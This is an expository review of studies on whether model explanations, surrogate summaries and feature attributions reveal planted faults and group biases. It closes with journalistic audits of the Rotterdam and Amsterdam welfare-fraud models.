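The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. For each one, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. The judging classifier learned from explanations of 70 faulty and 70 clean models, labelled as faulty or clean. Its accuracy on explanations of the other 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 50%.

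The score has a basis in information theory. If the judging classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D_JS

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (D_JS) measures how much the explanations of faulty models differ from those of clean ones. It is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were not ideal, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

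The table shows the range of accuracy over the three signals, in percent.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83 | 99–100 |
| Influential training images | 80–89 | 68–87 |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74 | 57–72 |

With heat maps of three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was at least 98% even for pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used. They concluded that explanations often contain information that people cannot perceive about a fault.

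They also exposed a weakness in the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a simplified test, they compared heat maps designed to reveal the fault with maps of pure noise. The measure for unknown faults was 0.991 for the designed maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. The judging classifier was right 82% of the time with the designed maps and 51% with the noise. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the similarity values, but it does not affect the ratings by the 200 participants.

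The classifier was trained on labelled explanations from 70 models with the very fault it had to find. A developer with a single model and an unknown fault could not collect such examples. The classifier may also have learned to recognise side effects of how the researchers trained the faulty models. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a heat map can contain traces of a fault that a person looking at it misses.

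### Planting words in text

Planted faults can also show which explanation method to use. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in film reviews and in comments labelled for toxicity. In different versions, the label depended on a single word, on two words appearing together, or on which of two words came first. They added these examples to the original training data, making it 20% larger.

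The models learned the planted rules, with at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts containing the words. Models trained on the original data were right on only 50% of those texts. On ordinary test data, the models with planted rules were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than the original ones, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

The researchers ranked the words of each text by importance and calculated

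precision = (planted words among the top k) / k

where k is the number of words in the planted rule. They averaged this over all texts. The table gives the range of precision across the three data sets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
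| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's internal representation, worked very well for BERT but often found only one of two planted words for the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked much better for the LSTM than for BERT. A developer who chose a method because it had worked on another model could easily miss a fault. A better way to choose would be to plant a similar fault in a copy of the developer's own data.

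This test shows whether a method puts the planted words where a reader would look. No people took part, so it doesn't show whether readers would recognise those words as a problem. An artificial word would probably stand out, whereas a real cue such as "not" or "you" looks ordinary.

### How data scientists read curves and rankings

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), came closer to behavioural data by using US census records with features such as age, education and weekly working hours. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. Six had an additive model with a curve for each feature, and the other five had SHAP, with rankings and plots of the features' contributions. Both tools offered global and local explanations.

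The researchers had planted errors in the data. For one error, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which created a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. Participants also answered two more questions about problems the researchers had not planted. The table shows how many participants noticed each problem.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| High earners' ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
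| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed the four errors planted in the data in 11 of 44 possible cases, or 25%. This figure is probably generous, because each error had its own question, such as one about the relationship between age and income, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer. Someone who had to search the whole model without such questions would probably find fewer.

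Some participants saw evidence of a fault and explained it away. One noticed the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used. On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a favourable rating for deployment.

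Only 1.9% of participants could accurately say what the score on the global explanation meant, and 48% misunderstood it completely. People who used the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately than people who used SHAP. Participants with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. Better tools and training might therefore help, although some experienced participants also accepted the nonsensical rankings.

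### What this means for rules about purchases

A heat map describes one image, so a developer may never look at an image that contains a spurious signal. A set of rules avoids this problem because each rule applies to everyone who meets its conditions, so the developer does not have to pick the right customer first. Each rule also names the features it uses.

Rules can hide a fault when the model relies on information that the surrogate doesn't receive. For example, if a model relies on the timing of purchases and the surrogate receives only totals for each category, no rule can include timing. Metafeatures can also hide a fault, because the reader may see only a group's label and not the strange page inside it.

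Recognising the fault may also be harder with purchases than with X-rays. Anyone who learns that a model estimates a child's age from a hospital tag knows something is wrong. The rule linking Square Cash with conscientiousness is less obviously a fault, and a reader can easily invent a reason for it. The participants who accepted the spike at age 38 in a simple plot did much the same.

Adebayo and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond images, and their numbers cannot be used to predict how often a manager would miss a fault in a page of rules. But the evidence from census data suggests that readable features alone do not solve the problem.

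The same design would work for purchases or page likes. In a dataset of 10,000 users, researchers could add a like for an invented page to the records of 300 users, all in the positive class. After training a model, they could add the page to other users' likes and calculate the spurious score by counting how many users' predicted class changed. They could then extract rules from this model and from a normal one and show both sets to readers, warning only half of them. Repeating the test with 30, 300 and 3,000 users who like the page would show how common a pattern must be before it appears in the rules, and how often readers object to it once it does. An ordinary page would make the test more realistic than an invented one, because an unfamiliar name might alert readers to the fault.

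### Can automated search replace a person's guess?

Concept activation could find the tag only when someone thought to test for it, so one remedy is to have a program propose the concepts to test. UNMASK does this for wording in text, and two recent systems do it for images.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces global explanations of an image classifier without needing training data. It searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier strongly assigns to a given class. One language model describes the pictures, and another writes a plain-language report on what the classifier seems to look for.

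The researchers tested the reports on classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one version of the training data, they had included too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. But the researchers had told the raters about the biases beforehand, so the ratings do not show that readers would find the biases on their own.

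A second test gives better evidence that the words are useful. The researchers used them to find groups of images on which a classifier might do badly, then retrained the classifier to do better on those groups. In a task where few of the blond people were men, accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% with groups labelled by hand. The search found useful cues without anyone naming them, but researchers already knew about the bias in this standard test set.

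*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) describes a system that flags suspicious concepts directly. The system breaks down a vision model's internal activity into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and calculates how strongly they influence one another. For each class, it looks for concepts that strongly influence the model's answer but seldom appear in images of that class. It flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found. The paper gives results for only these two classes, so it does not show how often the system misses a fault or flags a harmless concept.

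The rule for flagging concepts also depends on the images used to count them. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the tag appeared on the training images of one class. If a program counted concepts in those images, the tag would be both influential and frequent, so Chen, Li and Peng's rule would classify it as a genuine cause. They try to avoid this by combining images from three collections. A shop would need something similar, such as records from another year or country where the suspicious link is absent.

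Automated search can therefore save a person from guessing which cue to test, as additive curves do for an auditor who has not chosen an attribute in advance. A person still has to interpret the concepts, as Chen, Li and Peng acknowledge, and decide whether the model should use them. "Bird feeder" is easy to judge because a feeder is plainly not part of a hummingbird, but a payment app or a group of shops would be harder.

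## When does an accurate-looking summary mislead?

Readers can also miss a fault because the summary leaves it out. A high fidelity score does little to rule this out, because the score is an average over everyone, so it can be high even when the summary misdescribes how the model treats a small group.

Suppose a lender's model decides on 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom belong to a minority. The model approves 99% of the majority and 40% of the minority. A surrogate with a single rule that approves everyone agrees with the model on 9,405 of the 9,500 majority applicants and 200 of the 500 minority applicants, so its fidelity is 96.05%. Yet it shows no difference between the groups, when the model's approval rates differ by 59 percentage points. The surrogate's f-fidelity is also high, at 98%, if the auditor treats approval as the positive class, but it is zero if the positive class is refusal.

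A real surrogate would have more rules, but a small tree favours tests that separate large numbers of people, so it may leave out a test that matters for only 5% of applicants.

### Gaps in fidelity between groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how large these differences are. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four data sets, then fitted two surrogates to each model, an additive model and a small decision tree. The table shows, in percentage points, how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average.

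| Data and groups | Logistic regression, additive surrogate | Logistic regression, tree | Neural network, additive surrogate | Neural network, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, by sex | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law students passing the bar exam, by race | 0.9 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Deaths in intensive care, by sex | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

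The shortfall was serious only in the law student data, which cover five racial groups. The other datasets compare two groups each, which leaves fewer chances for a surrogate to perform badly on one of them. The worst-affected group was not always the smallest, so an auditor cannot rely on size to decide which group to check.

The fidelity gaps for intensive care are small partly because of how fidelity was measured. When the tree copied the logistic regression, its fidelity differed by only 1.2 points between men and women. But few patients die, so a surrogate can agree with the model on most patients without ranking their risks in the same order. When Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by AUC, which depends on the ranking, the gap was 8.1 points.

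They also proved how errors in a surrogate distort the apparent bias of a model. Let the error for each person be the surrogate's output minus the model's. Then

surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error in group A − average error in group B

In the lending example, the surrogate wrongly approves 1% of the majority and 60% of the minority. It therefore understates the gap in approval rates by 60 − 1 = 59 percentage points.

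These errors can go in either direction, so they can cancel out. If a different surrogate wrongly approved 150 minority applicants and wrongly refused another 150, it would still agree with the model on only 40% of the minority, but its approval rate for them would match the model's. It would show the right gap between the groups while giving the wrong reasons for it. An auditor therefore needs both the share of disagreements and the average signed error for each group.

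Training a surrogate on equal numbers of people from each group made little difference in most cases, and in one case it made the gap between them much larger. Using only features with no statistical link to sex worked better. For intensive care, this cut the gaps in ordinary fidelity to between 0 and 0.6 points, though some gaps in AUC remained. Few developers could do the same with page likes, because thousands of pages carry some information about sex.

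Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked for similar differences in local explanations. They compared six methods on three data sets, using several measures of quality. One measure is how far the model's output moves after small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant. A large movement means the explanation left out something that mattered.

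The quality of local explanations differed significantly between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%), well above the eight or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. In 20 of the 36 combinations of method, model and data, at least one measure showed a difference. Each comparison used only five repeated runs, so the individual results are uncertain. These differences also matter for global summaries, because some of them, such as the ranking of web addresses for the luxury retailer's model, are sums of local explanations.

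Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but list fever and heart rate for female patients, doctors will distrust the model for men and keep trusting it for women.

All these data sets have at most a few dozen features, so the size of the gaps in behavioural data is unknown. There is some reason to expect them to be larger, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that trees limited to fewer features sometimes had larger gaps, and a readable summary of 55,814 pages has to leave out nearly all of them.

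### Equally good summaries that disagree

Even if a summary fits every group well, another may fit just as well using different features. Chang and colleagues, whose two models of reoffending gave different results for race, found more such differences when they trained additive models with several algorithms on ten data sets. Four of the algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 points of one another, but their models' curves often differed.

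On the reoffending data, a method that tends to produce flat curves showed no effect of a defendant's length of stay in jail on risk, while a method that produces smooth curves showed risk rising steeply with length of stay. Their AUCs were 74.2% and 74.3%, too close to justify choosing one over the other on accuracy.

The choice of algorithm can also determine whether a fault is visible. In one set of intensive-care records, a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen was usually missing for healthier patients. The blanks had been filled with the average, 332, so many low-risk patients had exactly that value. Curves built from small trees showed a sudden drop in predicted risk at 332, which would prompt most readers to ask what was special about that number. A model with smooth curves had an AUC only 0.6 points lower, but its curve could not change so sharply, so it spread the effect over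 values from 300 to 600 and hid the cause.

Chang and colleagues fitted these models to recorded outcomes, not to a black-box model's outputs. Surrogates should disagree less if the black-box model labels extra cases for training them, but this does not help if two features nearly always occur together.

Suppose 300 of a shop's 1,000 customers buy nappies, 300 buy baby wipes and 290 buy both. A model predicts "parent" for everyone who buys nappies and ignores wipes. A surrogate that predicts "parent" for everyone who buys wipes differs from the model on the ten people who buy only nappies and the ten who buy only wipes, so its fidelity is 98%. The surrogate matches most of the model's predictions but uses a product that the model ignores. Adding more customers with the same buying habits would not change the fidelity.

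*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a similar example with race. A fairly accurate surrogate for a model that uses only age and criminal history could contain the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions", because they show how predictions vary with the features but may not show how the model makes them.

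An organisation can also choose the most flattering of several summaries that fit the model about equally well, so an outsider should ask how many others it tried.

### What feature attributions cannot establish

Many feature rankings come from attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to the model's output in one case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods can fail completely at showing whether a model responds to a feature.

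Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the number it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, one of the heat map methods in the X-ray experiment.

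For example, suppose a model scores a shop's customers using only the number of days since their last visit, which is spread evenly between 0 and 20. The shop wants to know how the model treats a customer at 15 days. Because the model has only one feature, any complete method must attribute to that feature the customer's score minus the average score.

- Model A gives a score of 0.5 to everyone from 10 to 20 days and 0 to everyone else. The average is 0.25, so the attribution is 0.25. But moving the customer from 15 to 16 days changes nothing.
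- Model B gives a score of |days − 10| / 10. The average is 0.5 and so is this customer's score, so the attribution is 0. But moving the customer from 15 to 16 days raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6.

The feature with a positive attribution has no local effect, while the feature with an attribution of zero has a strong one. The attributions depend on how the model treats customers far from 15 days, which is irrelevant to the shop's question.

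Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model ignores a feature near a given case or responds to it in some particular way. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a model that responds, and specificity is the probability of clearing a model that does not, both taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

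sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. As in the example, the proof relies on the fact that one can change a flexible model far from the case until the attribution takes any chosen value, without changing the model's behaviour near the case. Two models that behave differently near the case can therefore have the same attribution, and nobody can tell them apart from that number.

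The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case, that the baseline includes values outside the small range the question concerns, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such counterexamples. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and the methods generally give the right answer for them. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, so it probably applies to the number of purchases in a category. It does not apply to a page like, which is either 0 or 1. It also does not cover rules extracted from a whole model, because it concerns attributions for single cases.

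A worst-case result also does not show how well the methods work on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the attributions had predicted if the output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

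The alternative they recommend is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, then n random changes within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each change has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five changes detect it with a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply if several features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing one suspicious feature is therefore cheap, while a blind search through combinations of thousands of pages is impossible. A summary is still useful for deciding what to test.

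Grouping related features may avoid part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can. This gives metafeatures some theoretical support. If nappies and wipes are in one group, they share a single score, so the summary no longer has to assign importance to one or the other, but that score doesn't show which of the two the model uses.

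### Should the model be readable from the start?

Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of black-box models at all. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, so a surrogate used alongside that model must differ from it in some cases. If its fidelity is 90%, it is wrong about a tenth of cases, and a reader cannot tell whether a given explanation is one of them. A developer looking for a fault also has to examine both models.

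Rudin's main example is COMPAS. If people mistype 1% of the answers on its long questionnaire, most completed forms will contain an error. A three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On the Broward County data, this model is about as accurate as COMPAS.

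The algorithm that found these rules, CORELS, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of cases. A surrogate can involve a similar trade-off between errors and size, but CORELS's rules are the model itself, so fidelity to another model is not a concern.

Rudin also argues that accurate readable models should be common. Because data sets are finite, many different models may predict almost equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This same variety makes summaries ambiguous. Equally accurate readable models may still differ in which features they suggest matter in the world, as those of Chang and colleagues did, but each one correctly shows how it makes its own predictions.

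Chang and colleagues' results support Rudin on ordinary data. Across their ten data sets, which have between 6 and 57 features, the best additive models had an average AUC of 86.6%. Boosted trees that could combine features also averaged 86.6%, and random forests averaged 85.5%. But the additive models did noticeably worse on some data sets. On one set of intensive-care records, the best additive model reached 83.5% and a random forest reached 86.0%.

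Supporters of black-box models reply that behavioural data are different, because thousands of weak predictors together predict better than any short list. Rudin's claim covers only structured data with naturally meaningful features, which hardly describes 55,814 columns of page likes. The Facebook results support this reply, since the metafeature rules were 5.6 points less accurate than the full model.

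That comparison probably overstates how much worse a readable model predicts, because Ramon and colleagues designed those rules to copy the full model, mistakes included. A readable model trained on the true labels with a modern algorithm might do better. On the Libimseti data, a small tree apparently even beat the full model. The difference depends on whether a few common features carry most of the information, so nobody can settle the question for behavioural data in general.

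One of Rudin's two policy proposals suits this uncertainty. It would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. If a bank reported that a readable model was, for example, two points less accurate, a regulator could judge whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model that nobody can inspect fully. The stricter proposal would forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

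### Aiming the explanation at a suspected harm

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) take the opposite view to Rudin. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, they argue that a regulator can often do better by allowing a complex model and checking a simple description of it, as long as the description concerns the harm the regulator is worried about.

In their analysis, the regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's scores on a few features. Most explanation methods would choose the set of features S that best reproduces the scores:

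choose S to minimise the average of (f(x) − β·x_S)²

Here f(x) is the model's score, x_S contains the chosen features and β their weights. If the regulator is worried about unequal treatment of two groups, Blattner and colleagues prove that a different choice is better under their assumptions:

choose S to minimise the average of (g − β·x_S)²

where g is 1 for members of the majority and 0 for everyone else. The best features to examine are those that best predict group membership, even if they have little influence on the average score.

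One of their examples is a company that screens job applicants. Half the applicants have a degree. Suppose 30% have a gap in their employment history. If both facts affect the score equally, the one-feature summary with the higher fidelity will use the degree, because applicants differ more on it (the variance is 0.25, compared with 0.21). But if women have gaps more often than men and degrees equally often, any difference in scores between the sexes comes from the gaps, which the company needs to know about and this summary leaves out.

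Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. A lender's boosted-tree model was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. They let the lender keep using a complex model but imposed limits on the simple description of it. When the description was chosen to fit the scores as well as possible, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When it was aimed at group differences, the gap fell almost to zero and the scores still predicted repayment well. Forcing the lender to use a simple linear model instead reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

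The experiment measures how well a regulator can control a lender through a description, so it does not show whether a person reading the description would notice a problem. It also compares complex models with a regression on a few variables, a weaker alternative than the readable models Rudin recommends. The ordinary description achieved most of the improvement, so targeting the description added a modest benefit.

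A regulator can use the same method to look for patterns that may not last. If the concern is recessions, the regulator would choose features whose link with repayment changes between good and bad times. Blattner and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a credit line secured on a home, which might be a good sign when the economy is growing and a bad sign in a downturn. The regulator needs records from both periods to identify such features.

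For page likes, a developer who suspected sex bias could fit a second surrogate to the metafeatures that best predict sex, in addition to the usual tree. This works only for a harm that someone has thought of. A general summary has a better chance of revealing a problem that nobody suspects, such as a model's reliance on a passing fashion.

### Checks before relying on a summary

A developer should start by calculating fidelity and average error separately for each group. If the test set contains only 50 members of a minority, a measured fidelity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, compared with about 3.5 points for 500 members. Fidelity does not depend on true labels, so the developer can enlarge a small group by adding records of people whose outcomes are still unknown.

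The developer should then fit several surrogates, using different algorithms and different samples, and keep all those with fidelity close to the best. The developer should first examine any feature that appears in all of them. If some contain nappies and others contain wipes, the summaries do not show which one the model uses, and the developer should test both. Agreement among surrogates is weaker evidence than it seems if they all received the same limited set of features.

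To find out which features a black-box model relies on, we have to test the model itself. In the shop example, deleting nappies from the records changes the model's prediction for all 300 people who bought them, while deleting wipes changes no predictions. Ordinary customer records cannot replace this test because the two products nearly always appear together. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make a related point about groups, arguing that recorded data cannot establish whether explanations are fair without assumptions about cause and effect.

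Whether a person liked a page is a binary feature, so the test needs only one extra run per person. Changing a single like seldom changes a classification, so the developer should also remove the whole metafeature and count the changed predictions separately for each group. If removing it changes 2% of predictions overall but 30% of those for a minority, a developer who looks only at the overall rate would miss the large effect on that minority.

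## What have audits of systems in use found?

The tests suggested in the last section require an auditor to run the model and to know which group each person belongs to. Auditors of systems in use often can't do both. Journalists who examined welfare-fraud models in two Dutch cities had different kinds of access, so their results help show what an auditor can learn from the model itself and what requires a record of its mistakes.

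### Rotterdam: the whole model but no outcomes

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the trained model, a list of its 315 variables, and the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the source code of some charts. The city never released the labels, which recorded whether each investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not.

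The model adds up the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so nobody can read it directly. The city's global explanation was a ranking of the variables by importance. Age came first, with nearly three times the importance of the next variable, but such a ranking does not show whether being young raises or lowers the score.

To find out, the journalists changed the records and ran the model again. For sex, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to female in one and male in the other, and compared the scores:

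effect of sex = average of f(x with sex = female) − average of f(x with sex = male)

Here f(x) is the model's score for record x. Nothing else in the record changes, so any difference in score shows that the model relies on sex.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the high-risk threshold. Changing only age could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, 2.22 times as many people exceeded the threshold as when they set it to good. Rotterdam later agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

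Comparing the scores of real people gave different results from changing one variable at a time. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing sex alone made a difference of almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had partly hidden the effect of sex. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists changed the data so that everyone was the parent of one child. Most of the over-representation therefore came from other variables, such as relationship history.

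These edits can produce records of unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a small child, so the journalists repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the training data. The results were mostly similar.

They also found signs of overfitting and spurious patterns, mainly by looking at the data. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample as large as the training set would have included about 880. Age was the model's most important variable, but there were very few examples at the ages where scores were highest. Another variable recorded the language a person spoke, and many people had the code "0", which the city could not explain. People with this code were over-represented in the high-risk group.

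The way the city collected its cases could also bias the model. Some came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or investigations of one type of person, such as all young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. About half of the training cases were labelled as fraud, compared with 21% in a random sample. If tips uncover more fraud than other methods and more often concern women, the model will learn to associate women with fraud. A summary of the model could show that it gives women higher scores, but not that the city's choice of whom to investigate was the cause.

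Without the labels, the journalists could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had committed more fraud or whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. At a fraud rate of 21%, 100 investigations would find about 32 cases instead of 21. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists received it, because its own tests had found bias that the city could not remove.

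### Amsterdam: a readable model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to select new welfare applications for investigation. It is a better test of whether readability helps, because the city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a curve for each feature. People could read it directly, without a surrogate model, as Rudin recommends.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Amsterdam's welfare model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also mentions income and housing.

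The city left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also dropped age and some other variables after a council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected, so people outside the project found problems by looking at a list of inputs. The council still opposed the model as a whole.

Amsterdam gave the journalists the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for eight ways of dividing applicants into groups. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that this required trust. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures differed slightly from those in its own bias report.

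### Four ways to measure the same bias

The totals let the journalists compare the model's mistakes between groups. In the table, TP is the number of applications that the model flagged correctly, FP the number it flagged wrongly, and TN the number it correctly did not flag. The figures are for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
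| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the first three measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was harsher on Dutch ones, because a larger share of those it flagged had done nothing wrong. Simple arithmetic links these measures:

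false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

For Dutch applicants, the false positive share is 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 0.137. If two groups have the same false positive share but the model flags one of them more often, their false discovery rates must differ. The city therefore could not equalise both measures, and it chose to equalise the false positive share so that needless investigations would fall evenly on each group.

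### The correction and the live pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

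To correct this, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. One common formula for such weights is

weight = (share of cases in the group × share with the label) / share with both

Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Each of the 40 Western applicants gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, and each of the 60 non-Western applicants gets 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. The other Western applicants get 0.83 and the other non-Western applicants 1.25. Each group then counts as having 50 cases that deserved investigation, so the model no longer learns that nationality and the label are correlated.

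On the test applications, this removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias changed direction. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, test | Corrected model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
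| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, little changed | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations than before, and the model was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved one. In its register entry, the city had promised fewer investigations and better selection than by caseworkers. It had also stated that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city left these claims in place when it last changed the entry in September 2025.

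The flood of investigations has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Anyone using the model's score as a probability has to adjust for this:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds in real life / odds in the training data)

The model flagged everyone with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, the real odds at that cutoff are 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. The calculation assumes that the two sets of applications differ only in how many deserved investigation, but it suggests that the cutoff was far too low. As Lighthouse Reports points out, the city could easily have raised it.

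The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If a model wrongly flags 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rate is 22% higher for women, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The applicants may also have changed, and the city admitted that deciding what counted as investigation-worthy was partly subjective. In the pilot, the bias by sex and nationality was in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias.

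Reading the model would not have revealed the change between the test and live use, whatever its cause, because the city had corrected the model before the pilot and its curves should have been the same in both. The journalists used the readable model to see how each answer changed a hypothetical applicant's score, but they found all the biases they reported by counting the model's mistakes in each group.

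The curves could have helped the city trace the first model's bias. In an additive model, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps for each feature, so the city could have calculated how much of the gap came from, for example, the number of addresses. This would have explained the difference in scores, but the city would still have needed outcome data to show how many of the extra investigations were unnecessary.

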